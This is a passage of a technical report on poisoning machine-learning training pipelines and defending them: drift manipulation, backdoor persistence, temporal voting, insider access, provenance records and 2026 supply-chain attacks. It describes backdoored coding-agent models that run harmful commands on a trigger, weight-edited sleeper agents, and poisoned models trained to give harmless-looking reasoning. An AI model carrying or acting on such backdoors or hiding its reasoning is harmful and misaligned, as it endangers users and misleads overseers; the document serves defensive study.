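The loss measures the model's errors, and η is the learning rate. A gradient lists how fast the loss, on either the test data or the new batch, would change as each weight increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With ordinary data the total is usually positive, so the update reduces the test loss, but a harmful batch makes the total negative, so the test loss rises. The preparatory batches leave the test loss nearly the same while moving the weights to a point where the final batch makes the total much more negative.

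An accuracy check after each update measures the current loss, not this sensitivity, so it would pass the preparatory batches. Pang and colleagues also tested their attack against anomaly detection and gradient clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the weights. It got past these defences more successfully than ordinary poisoning.

The attack is hard to carry out. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that it involves interacting with the training process and adjusting the data to the model's current state. The attack also depends on the order of the batches. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) distinguishes between updating a model as each record arrives and storing records in a buffer for periodic retraining. The spam filter uses a buffer, and if the provider shuffles the week's mail before training, the attacker's sequence is lost. Yandex's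 music recommender, which sends out new weights every ten minutes, is closer to the setting that Pang and colleagues studied, although an outsider would not normally know its weights.

### False drift and masked drift

When a pipeline retrains in response to drift, an attacker can also influence when the model learns. A drift detector is a program that monitors the model's errors or the statistics of incoming data. It typically has two alarm levels. At the first, the pipeline starts saving recent records and training a replacement model on them, and at the second, it switches to the replacement.

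*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two main harms. An attacker can create false drift while the real data is stable, so that the pipeline replaces a good model with one trained on poison. An attacker can also mask real drift with records that contradict it, so that the model adapts late or not at all. In the spam filter, false "not spam" reports on a new type of fraud would mask drift in this way. False drift can also waste money on labelling, because pipelines that pay experts to label only a few records tend to choose the ones that look new.

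The researchers tested five existing drift detectors on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records. In one set of tests, they randomly changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the records. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial records, each group consistent enough to pass for a genuine new pattern.

As the share of wrong labels rose, the models that relied on existing detectors became less accurate, in many cases approaching random guessing. The artificial groups did more harm with much less data. A hundred groups contain 25,000 records, or 2.5% of the shortest streams, but all five detectors scored worse against the groups than against wrong labels on every stream. The paper calls its score a loss of robustness, although higher values are better in its tables.

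Korycki and Krawczyk also built their own detector, a small neural network that learns what the current data looks like and limits the influence of records that don't fit. It had the best score on all 12 streams in both sets of tests. But the tests didn't include attacks tailored to it, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

A drift detector and the classifier it serves often use different techniques, so an attack designed for one may not work on the other. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines this for malware, testing drift detectors against both poisoning and evasion. In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises a malicious file so that an already trained model misses it.

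### How long a backdoor lasts

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) planted backdoors in image classifiers, then repeatedly updated them on clean images, starting each update from the previous model's weights. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. To imitate drift, the researchers rotated the digits by another four degrees before each update and gradually changed the colours of the photographs. Without updates, accuracy on the digits would have dropped from 99% to 46% over 15 rounds.

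The attacker could poison only one batch, either the data for the original model or the data for its first update. By default, the attacker poisoned 10% of that batch. The researchers counted how many clean updates the backdoor survived before its success rate fell below 50%.

Backdoors with all three types of trigger faded as the updates continued, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed the same. They usually lasted longer when the attacker had poisoned the original training data instead of an update. Backdoors with conspicuous triggers lasted longer than those with subtle ones, and backdoors faded sooner when drift was faster because the model had more to relearn.

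The amount of poison had a less predictable effect. For a simplified class of models, Li and colleagues proved that a backdoor fades within a number of training steps given by:

steps = αγ / (ε × (ασₚ + (1 − α)σ꜀))

α is the poisoned share of the data, and ε is how close the weights must come to those of a clean model. γ and σₚ describe the curvature of the loss on poisoned data, and σ꜀ describes it on clean data. If σₚ and σ꜀ are equal, the number of steps needed to remove the poison is proportional to α. Neural networks followed this pattern only at low poisoned shares. Beyond a certain point, more poison made the backdoor disappear sooner, and at high enough shares it did not survive even one update. The researchers could not explain this.

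Raising the learning rate during updates erased the backdoors, but a constantly high rate reduced accuracy on the photographs from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raised the rate steeply and then lowered it again removed most backdoors in a single update and kept accuracy at 91%. A provider can use this schedule without knowing whether there is a backdoor. However, it was tested only on small pictures with artificial drift and against an attacker who poisoned the data once. Backdoors lasted longer when the attacker kept adding poison.

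Partial fading can make a backdoor harder to find. Neural Cleanse searches a classifier for possible triggers on the assumption that a trigger nearly always works. When Li and colleagues set it to look for triggers that work half the time, clean models scored an average of 2.27, above the threshold of 2 for marking a model as backdoored.

### Backdoors built to last, and poison that causes forgetting

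Continual learning methods train a model on a series of tasks without keeping all the old data. Some identify the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks and penalise changes to them. This protects old knowledge but could also protect a backdoor.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary backdoors fail in continual learning because later training overwrites them, and presents two designs that survive. One slightly changes how the training program calculates the loss on every task, which in most pipelines would require access to the code. The other needs only one task and places the backdoor in the parts of the model that change least. Both evaded two existing defences. Fading is therefore weak protection against an attacker who plans for it. In language models too, clean training nearly erased some backdoors and barely affected others.

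An attacker can also make a model forget an earlier task by poisoning the data for a later one, as Liu and Ditzler (2023) showed in *PACOL*. In the simpler version, the attacker takes examples from the earlier task, gives them wrong labels and adds them to the new data. In the subtler version, the attacker keeps the correct labels on new examples but alters the examples slightly, so that each pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as a mislabelled old example would. Poisoning about 1% of the data can be enough, and performance on other tasks may look normal.

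A spam filter retrained from a warm start might lose the ability to detect a type of fraud that criminals use only at tax time. The release gate's tests would not reveal this in October, because they use recent mail.

### Letting models from different periods vote

Most defences assume a limit on how much poison the attacker can supply. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes a limit on the attacker's time. An attacker with enough accounts can send any number of messages today but can't make them arrive any earlier.

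A method called temporal aggregation trains one new model per period, such as a day or a month, using only the latest n periods of data. The pipeline keeps the latest k models and decides each output by a vote among them. Training takes no more computing power than usual because the older models already exist. Running k models takes more, although they can share most of the computation if they differ only in their final layers.

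The guarantee comes from counting how many models an attack can reach. Suppose the attacker is active for d consecutive periods, from period s to period s + d − 1. The model trained at the end of period j uses data from periods j − n + 1 to j. It contains poison only if two conditions hold:

- It was trained after the attack began, so j ≥ s.
- Its oldest data is no later than the end of the attack, so j − n + 1 ≤ s + d − 1, which means j ≤ s + d + n − 2.

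There are n + d − 1 values of j from s to s + d + n − 2, so the attack affects at most that many models. The same sum gave 16 poisoned filters for a ten-day attack on a seven-day window.

With n = 2 and d = 3, the attack affects at most four models. In the worst case, all four switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two votes per model, or eight in total. The attack therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than eight votes, however many records the attacker poisoned. For example, if 24 models vote 17 to 7 that a message is spam and the attacker flips four of the 17, the result is still 13 to 11 for spam. A vote of 16 to 8 could become a tie.

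The calculation also applies to data that may already be poisoned. If today's lead is more than eight, no past attack of three periods or fewer can have changed the answer.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines published between 2012 and 2017. The models assigned each headline to one of 41 categories, using only data from earlier months. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, a sizeable share of the answers was provably safe from attacks lasting at most six to nine months. The same was true of attacks that began at most eight to 11 months earlier, even if they were still going on.

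### What the vote costs and where it fails

Average accuracy fell only a little, from 54.09% for a single model trained on the latest month to 53.15% for one trained on the latest 12 months. Adding more voters also reduced accuracy slightly. But older data affected some categories much more than others. On world news, where the subjects change quickly, going from one month of data to 12 cut a single model's accuracy from 59.00% to 25.56%. On college news, the extra examples raised it from 42.30% to 57.28%.

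Spam is probably more like world news. With 24 daily models voting, a new type of spam that the older models accept would keep getting through until 13 models had learned to recognise it, which takes nearly two weeks. The vote delays the effect of all new data, including both an attacker's data and honest reports of a new fraud.

The guarantee also requires that an attacker cannot backdate a record, although they may choose when to submit one or delay somebody else's. The mail provider can meet this condition by using its own servers' arrival times instead of the date in the message, but an attacker with write access to the archive could change those times. Split-view poisoning causes a similar problem because a picture substituted today may sit at an address that has been in the dataset for years. The timestamp therefore has to record when the pipeline last downloaded the picture.

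Each model must also learn only from its own periods. A warm start would break this rule by passing poison from one model to the next. A feature such as a sender's history would also break it, because it carries months of old reports into today's records. If all the models use the same pretrained encoder and it contains a backdoor, every vote could be wrong at once.

Long attacks, such as Boiling Frog attacks that go on for weeks by design, defeat the method even when all these conditions hold. With 24 models trained on one day each, a 12-day attack can affect half the votes, so even a unanimous result is no longer guaranteed. If the provider kept its seven-day window for each model, the guarantee would cover attacks of at most five days. The ten-day attack from the start of this section would reach 16 of the 24 models and could decide the vote.

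ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* considers an attacker who keeps adding poison while the model keeps learning. It treats this as a game in which the attacker chooses each move to make the model less accurate, and calculates a certificate of how much damage the attacker can do. Temporal aggregation offers no such guarantee once an attack has gone on too long, but it may delay the attacker's success. Wang and Feizi point out that a delay would give detection programs more data in which to find the poison.

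## Write access to data stores, pipeline code and model registries

Limits on user reports, arrival times and rolling windows restrict what an outsider can send to a pipeline. They do little against an attacker with write access, who can change the stored data or the checks directly.

### Seven places to make a change

The table lists where such an attacker could alter the spam filter's pipeline, and which records would be most likely to reveal it.

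| Place | What a change there can do | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Raw storage | Add, alter or delete stored messages | Storage access log; comparison with copies made on arrival |
| Label table | Turn "spam" into "legitimate" for chosen messages | Database change log; customers' original clicks |
| Feature store | Improve a sender's history for every model that reads it | Write log; a fresh calculation from the raw data |
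| Transformation code | Change the features of every message from then on | Code repository's history; the code version recorded for each run |
| Scheduler | Change the training window, skip a check or postpone retraining | History of the schedule's settings; list of steps each run completed |
| Training job | Change the learning rate, the loss calculation or the starting weights | The job's recorded code, packages, settings and inputs |
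| Registry | Replace or edit an approved model | Upload log; hash of the file that the mail servers loaded |

Altered code affects every training run until someone finds it, whereas an altered message leaves the training window after seven days. If an attacker edits the transformation code to ignore links to one website, the stored messages and labels remain correct, but new filters learn nothing from those links.

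Some logs lack the detail an auditor needs. If an entry records only that an account updated 5,000 labels, the auditor can't tell what the old labels were, so the database also has to keep the previous values. If an attacker removes the validation step from a scheduled run, the scheduler's log may contain no entry for that step and no error message. The auditor will notice only by comparing the run with a list of the steps it should have included.

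The training job can read the data and save a model, and it often runs code from outside the organisation. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) considers a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on private data. The company controls its training scripts and data preparation, but some models load only with code supplied by their author. A malicious author can use that code to make the model memorise secrets from the private data, then extract them by querying the deployed model. Because this code runs with the training job's access, it could presumably plant a backdoor too.

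### Changing the finished model

Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a "model swap attack", in which an attacker replaces the finished model at deployment and so bypasses every defence applied to the data.

An attacker with write access to the registry can also edit the existing model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*), so an audit of the training data and the training run would not reveal the backdoor.

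Banerjee considers direct changes to weights fairly easy to detect. Deleting weights sets them to zero, which is obvious to anyone who inspects them. Adding noise raises the loss sharply, which developers can notice because they routinely save copies of the model during training and record each copy's loss. But an edit to a few neurons that matter only after a trigger might hardly change the average loss. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual weights. A check that takes less computation is to compare the stored file's hash with one computed when training finished, provided the attacker could not change that hash as well.

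### Attacks with valid credentials

In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson studied Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI, three cloud services for building and running models. Both work for X-Force Red, IBM's security testing team. They assumed the attacker already had valid credentials, perhaps from phishing an employee or finding a key in public code. With those credentials, the attacker can use the platform's normal functions and doesn't need a flaw in its software.

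In their worked examples, the researchers used stolen credentials to copy models from Azure and Vertex AI and private datasets from BigML. Their longer whitepaper also demonstrates data poisoning with stolen credentials. These demonstrations don't show that criminals have poisoned a company's models this way. The danger also depends on the stolen account's permissions, since an account that can download a dataset may not be able to change it.

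Theft can still help an intruder poison data later. Banerjee points out that an intruder who can see a developer's data filters can write poisoned examples that pass them. An intruder with access to the spam filter's validation rules could test messages against them privately, then send those that passed as ordinary mail.

Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of machine learning platforms such as BigML and Vertex AI. BigML's API keys don't expire, so a key that leaked years ago may still work. For Vertex AI, Hawkins and Thompson recommend turning on the audit logs that record access to data. A team that turns them on only after an incident won't have a record of what the intruder did.

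### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft's security researchers in November 2026, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let attackers run code on other people's computers. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft that measured an attack of this kind.

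The simulated attacker fine-tunes an open model for coding and publishes the result. If an agent using that model later reads a file or filename containing the trigger, the model issues a harmful command, which the surrounding software executes. In the tests, these commands deleted the user's files, leaked the user's later commands or let the attacker connect to the computer.

Syros and colleagues used two models, with four and nine billion weights. For every 100 clean records, they added 25 or 50 poisoned ones and the same number of matching records without the trigger, so poisoned records made up about 17% or 25% of the total. On code projects unlike those in training, the attack succeeded in 33–63% of trials with the smaller amount of poison and 84–95% with the larger.

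The poisoned fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary coding. The smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. The researchers then briefly trained on clean tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful solutions. The score rose to 35.6%, higher than before the poisoning, but the attack's success rate also rose slightly, to 96.2%. The larger model's score on a test of real software repairs fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and did not recover, largely because the model ran out of time more often. A release gate might therefore reject the larger model for poor performance but accept the smaller one.

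In another test, the backdoor worked only when the agent's software offered the model a particular tool. With the tool available, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. Without the tool, it never succeeded, even though the trigger was present. A team that tests a model with a reduced set of tools could miss such a backdoor even if its tests include the trigger.

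The attacker in this study controlled all of the training data and the training method. A model's supplier and an intruder who has taken over a training job both have that much control, but a contributor who can only submit records does not. The attack also relied on poisoned records in which the model's written reasoning openly acknowledged the trigger. Without that text, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Anyone who read those records would probably notice the acknowledgement, but Syros and colleagues cite another 2026 study that trained a poisoned model to produce harmless-looking reasoning.

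### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). The next month it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), according to the state-owned Legal Weekly, cited by Insurance Journal (2024).

ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company said this had disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but not its official projects. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* noted that it also rejected rumours of losses involving millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors.

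Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a Beijing court had accepted the lawsuit, which means only that it agreed to hear the case. The reports establish that the intern was dismissed and sued, but the tampering and its motive remain ByteDance's allegations. ByteDance accused the intern of disrupting training, which is different from teaching a model to misbehave after release.

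### Theft and code execution are not poisoning

Attackers have broken into the systems around AI models. In November 2026, two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for services that automatically build and release software. Kovacs (2026) reports the theft in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, where "poisoned" means that the package contained malicious code, not that anyone had altered training data. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who collected credentials from exposed AI systems, maintained their access and mined cryptocurrency.

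Malicious model files are also well documented. Hawkins and Thompson cite an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, contained code that gave the attacker remote access to any computer that loaded them. Safer file formats and file scanners can stop such code from running when a model loads, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they can't detect harmful behaviour learned in the weights. Detecting that behaviour requires a different kind of scan, such as the one proposed in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

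Some of these intruders may have had enough access to change labels or models. To show that they made such changes, an investigator would need to find altered data, code or weights and link them to a change in a model's behaviour. The confirmed poisoning cases described earlier, including Tay and VirusTotal, involved data that outsiders submitted through normal channels. This doesn't rule out poisoning by intruders, because someone with write access may also be able to delete the evidence.

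### Four controls and their gaps

There is little published advice on controls. Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024), in *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps*, found only 13 suitable sources, 12 of them from a general web search rather than the academic literature. Six sources recommended combining access controls with logs of user activity. Only one recommended dedicated accounts for automated services, and only one recommended signing models to prevent tampering.

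**Separate identities.** Each stage of the pipeline runs under its own account, with only the permissions it needs. The collection program can add messages but not change them, and the training job can read features and submit a model. An intruder who steals the training job's credentials can produce a bad model but can't relabel the mail. However, an attacker who controls an administrator's account or the scheduler can bypass this separation, because administrators can change the permissions and the scheduler can often start jobs under any account.

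The mail archive is append-only, so nobody can change or delete a message until a fixed period has passed, and staff correct errors by adding new entries. This prevents an attacker from rewriting stored mail during that period, but an intruder using the collection program's account can still add poisoned messages. The mail provider may also have to delete some messages early at customers' request, and an attacker could misuse that exception to remove evidence.

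**Two-person approval.** A second employee must approve any change to the transformation code or any bulk change to labels. The provider can't review a million customer clicks a day this way, so it needs to set a threshold above which label changes require approval. If staff could change up to 99 labels at a time without approval, an attacker who changed 99 every hour would alter 16,632 labels in a seven-day window, or 0.24% of the total. A daily limit on each account's unapproved changes would prevent this. A reviewer might also miss a subtle change to the code. Outside packages that update themselves bypass approval of the provider's own code, so the provider should require approval for new package versions too.

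The registry accepts models only from the training job's account, so an engineer can't upload one by hand. This doesn't help if the training job has used poisoned data or run malicious code, because the approved account then uploads the bad model. An attacker who controls the mail servers could also make them load a model from somewhere else. Banerjee recommends regularly comparing a hash of the deployed weights with a reference hash, which would reveal such a swap.

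### When a legitimate account is the attacker's

All four controls depend on accounts being used by their rightful owners. An intruder who takes over two engineers' accounts can propose a change with one and approve it with the other, and the logs will attribute both actions to the engineers. Signatures have the same weakness. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes attackers who hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious packages with valid signatures.

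A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, makes employees' accounts harder to steal. Automated jobs can't complete this step, and some of the credentials stolen in the November 2026 package attack were the kind these jobs use. The provider can issue each job a credential that expires when the run ends, which leaves a thief little time to use it. But malicious code running inside the job can use the credential while it is valid.

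The provider can also compare logs from different systems and keep copies where the pipeline's administrators can't edit them. Every model uploaded by the training account should match a run in the scheduler's log. If that account normally uploads models at midnight and one appears at three in the afternoon with no matching run, someone else is probably using the account. An intruder who changes the model during the midnight run would leave no mismatch. To detect that change, an auditor would have to test whether the recorded data and code could have produced the model.

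## Provenance records: hashes, signatures and lineage

An auditor who compares a deployed model with a saved hash also needs to know that nobody has changed the hash. The same problem arises at every earlier stage, with messages, labels, features and code. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what people and programs did to it. A well-built record lets an auditor detect changes, even those made by someone with an administrator's account.

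### One hash for seven million messages

The mail provider could hash the spam filter's seven-day window as a single file. Any later change to a message would change the hash, but an auditor would need all seven million messages to check one. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, avoids this.

Take four messages, A to D. A program hashes them to get a, b, c and d, and then computes:

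left = hash(a, b)

right = hash(c, d)

root = hash(left, right)

To prove that C is in the window, the provider gives the auditor C itself, d and left. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get right, combines that with left, and compares the result with the root. To fake the proof, someone would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

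Each extra level doubles the number of messages the tree can hold, so 23 levels can hold 8,388,608. Proving that one of seven million messages belongs to the window therefore takes 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 736 bytes in total. A list of every message's hash would take 224 megabytes.

To avoid rehashing the whole window every night, the provider can build one 20-level tree for each day's mail and join the seven daily roots with three more levels, for the same total of 23 levels. Each message's hash should also cover its label and arrival time, or someone could change "spam" to "legitimate" without affecting the root. If a customer corrects a report a few days later, the program has to recompute that day's tree, and the provider should keep both the old and new roots.

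Keeping the whole tree takes about 450 megabytes per window and lets an engineer find an altered message. To compare the old tree with a new one, the engineer starts at the root of both trees and follows the branch that differs, reaching the message after 23 steps. With the root alone, the engineer could tell only that something in the window had changed. The engineer could not use either the tree or the root to detect a message that the collection program had dropped before building the tree.

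The provider can publish a Merkle root without exposing anyone's mail. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes cryptographic commitments, which let someone fix a value now and reveal it later. A commitment has to be binding, so that nobody can reveal a different value, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the value until then. A Merkle root is binding. To make it hiding as well, the program should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of a message and its hash could find the label by trying both possibilities.

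### Signatures and public logs

A root is of little use if an intruder can replace it. A digital signature ties the root to its signer. The signer creates the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If the collection program signs each night's root, an intruder without the private key can edit the archive and compute a new root, but can't produce a valid signature for it.

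An intruder who has stolen the key can do both, and so can a dishonest administrator. The provider can guard against them by publishing each root in an append-only log such as Rekor, which the open-source signing project Sigstore runs. Rekor is itself a Merkle tree, in which each new entry takes the next empty place and changes the log's root. Anyone who saved an earlier root can ask for a short proof that the log still contains everything it did then. An administrator who edits Tuesday's mail on Friday could publish a new root for Tuesday, but the original root would still be in the log.

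This works only if outsiders save and compare the log's roots. Otherwise, the operator could show different versions of the log to different people. The provider publishes only 32 bytes a night, so the log contains no mail. If a customer asks, the provider can also delete a message but keep its hash, so that proofs for the other messages still work.

Sigstore also lets automated jobs sign without a long-lived private key that someone could steal. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how this keyless signing works for software packages. The job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a short-lived certificate. The certificate lists the code repository, the workflow file that defines the job, and the branch (a separate line of work in the repository) or tag (a label for one version) that the job ran from.

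### Joining the steps

A signed root covers the data at one moment. Each pipeline step can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that the step produced specific outputs from specific inputs, so that the records cover the whole pipeline.

In the spam filter, the feature extraction program would sign a statement containing the root of the mail window, the hash of its own code, the version of the sender histories it used and the root of the resulting features. The training job would sign a statement containing that feature root, the hashes of the training code and any starting weights, and the hash of the finished model. The release gate would add the model's hash, the root of the test messages and the score.

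The registry can then check that every input hash matches the output hash of the step before. If someone relabels messages between validation and feature extraction, the two hashes differ. If someone removes the validation step from the schedule, the features cannot be traced to validated data, and the registry can reject the model automatically.

Provenance records are often weakest where a program transforms the data. Balan and colleagues report that pipelines in 2025 could not fully verify the stage that turns raw data into a training set, and that nobody had yet built a pipeline that was verifiable end to end. For example, some cameras sign each picture they take, but cropping or resizing the picture invalidates the signature and changes the hash. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the auditor has to trust the software. The same problem arises when an image pipeline shrinks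 every picture before training.

An intruder who controls the training job can also make it sign a false attestation stating that it used the approved features when it used others.

### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), developed at Intel, addresses this problem for companies that train models on someone else's computers. It runs each step in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The computer's owner can't easily interfere with code in that area or read its data.

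Atlas has three main components. An attestation client runs beside the pipeline and records what it does. A transparency log, built as an append-only Merkle tree, stores the records. A verification service checks them. At each step:

1. The client hashes every input and asks the verification service to check it. The service checks the signatures, compares the hash with a known good value from the log, and traces the input's history back as far as its policy requires.
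2. The step runs in the trusted execution environment while the client records settings and changes to the data or weights.
3. The client hashes the outputs and signs an attestation with a key generated in the trusted hardware. The attestation includes the hash of each input's own attestation, which links the steps into a chain.
4. The log stores the attestation. If each pipeline has its own tree, the root of the earlier pipeline's tree goes into the later one.

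Atlas is designed to work even if the computing provider, the site that distributes the model, or the producer of the data or model is dishonest. But it relies on the log, the verifiers and the model's users. It also assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that everyone keeps their keys secure. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

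The prototype combines Intel's trusted hardware with Rekor and Kubeflow, a program that runs machine learning pipelines. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on two fine-tuning pipelines, one for the language model BERT and one for a model that ranks search results. The prototype slowed training by less than 8% in every case. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, but reusing earlier results cut it by up to half.

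Spoczynski and colleagues call these performance tests preliminary. They base their argument for the system's security on its design and did not test the prototype against attacks. Large neural networks would also be harder to cover than these two, because they train on graphics processors, where support for attestation was still limited, and often on many machines at once. The researchers left training across many machines for future work.

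A company can publish a known good hash for a base model or a fixed dataset, but nobody has one for the new data that automated retraining collects. For the spam filter, the reference would be a hash of whatever mail the collection program recorded that morning, including any poisoned messages.

### What other tools record

Most teams already use simpler tools that keep part of this record. Dataset versioning programs save earlier versions of a dataset so that a team can return to them. DVC stores hashes of data files alongside the team's code, and lakeFS offers similar version control for large cloud stores. Experiment trackers, such as Weights & Biases, log the settings, scores and models from each training run. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that trackers' records are usually unauthenticated, and that lakeFS doesn't let outsiders who receive the data verify its history.

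Other tools, such as OpenSSF Model Signing, are meant for outsiders. This format from the Open Source Security Foundation uses a signed list of the hashes of all of a model's files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the list can include datasets as well as weights and settings. When the paper was written, support for recording where the training data came from was still planned.

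SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how software was built. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a system's models, datasets, software and licences.

| Tool | What it records | Who vouches for it | Does it reach individual records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVC, lakeFS | Versions of data files | The team that runs the data store | Only if each record has its own file |
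| Experiment trackers | Settings, scores and models from each run | The training job, usually without a signature | Not normally |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A hash of every file in a bundle | Whoever holds the signing key or identity | No |
| SLSA | The source code, build system and settings behind a software package | The build system | No |
| AI bill of materials | Models, datasets, software and licences | The supplier that writes it | No |
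| Atlas | The inputs, outputs and code of each step | Trusted hardware, with a log that others can check | No, it hashes a dataset as a whole |

None of these tools would normally give an auditor a proof for a single message. Even Atlas's Merkle tree contains records about pipeline steps, not training examples. The mail provider would have to build its own Merkle tree of messages, but it could then save the root as a small file and hash or sign that file with any of the tools that work on files.

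### How widely people use them

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue with OpenSSF Model Signing since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle that signs models automatically when authors upload them.

Very few people used earlier signing methods where signing was optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted signatures on Hugging Face during 2023, before the OpenSSF format existed. Authors had signed only about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes to models, and 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a Java package registry that requires signatures, the share signed was 97.1%. Only 72.9% of those signatures were valid, and most of the others failed because public keys were expired or missing.

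Build attestations for software have spread further, but estimates vary with the packages counted. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages in four large registries had attestations for their latest version. Santos-Grueiro found attestations for at least one release of 43% of sampled packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 40% in PyPI, the main Python one. That sample included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, so it left out the many that are rarely updated.

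In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published a list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials, sorted into seven groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The elements include hashes, the models that a given model derives from, and the origin of its datasets, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). They supplement the elements expected of any software bill of materials, which CISA revised in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the AI list to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

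*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) uses a program that scores inventories for Hugging Face models out of 100 according to which fields contain information. A complete inventory can still be wrong, because a supplier could fill in every field but give a false origin for the training data.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Provenance can show where data came from and whether anyone changed it later, but not whether the data was harmless to begin with. If a spammer sends a poisoned message, the provider can still produce a valid 736-byte proof that it belongs to the window. Two attacks on software in 2026 showed that a step's output can also have valid provenance and be harmful when an attacker controls the step.

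On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers had planted code in a shared cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse. When TanStack's own release job loaded this code, the code took the job's signing identity and used it to publish the files. The attestations were valid and correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

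According to SLSA, npm's provenance reaches only Build Level 2 of the standard, although several reports said the attestations met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build system and signed records. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate jobs from each other and from the signing key, which would have blocked this attack. Even Level 3 doesn't establish that the source code is harmless.

The second attack, Miasma, hit packages that Red Hat maintains for its cloud console. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that attackers used a compromised GitHub account to insert malicious code into 32 packages. They had gained the account through a malicious code editor extension. Red Hat's bulletin doesn't discuss attestations. The security company Wiz investigated on the day the packages appeared, and its *Miasma* (2026) found that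 the attackers had bypassed code review and published the packages with valid SLSA attestations. Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence inside Red Hat npm Miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026) also describes the provenance signatures as authentic. Microsoft reports that the malware forged provenance, however, when it spread to other maintainers' packages.

Both attacks were designed to steal credentials, and there is no sign that either poisoned a model. But a training job that installs a malicious package could likewise produce a backdoored model with an accurate attestation. If the package was part of the approved code, a trusted execution environment would prove that the approved code ran but would not prevent the backdoor.

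### Checking what an attestation contains

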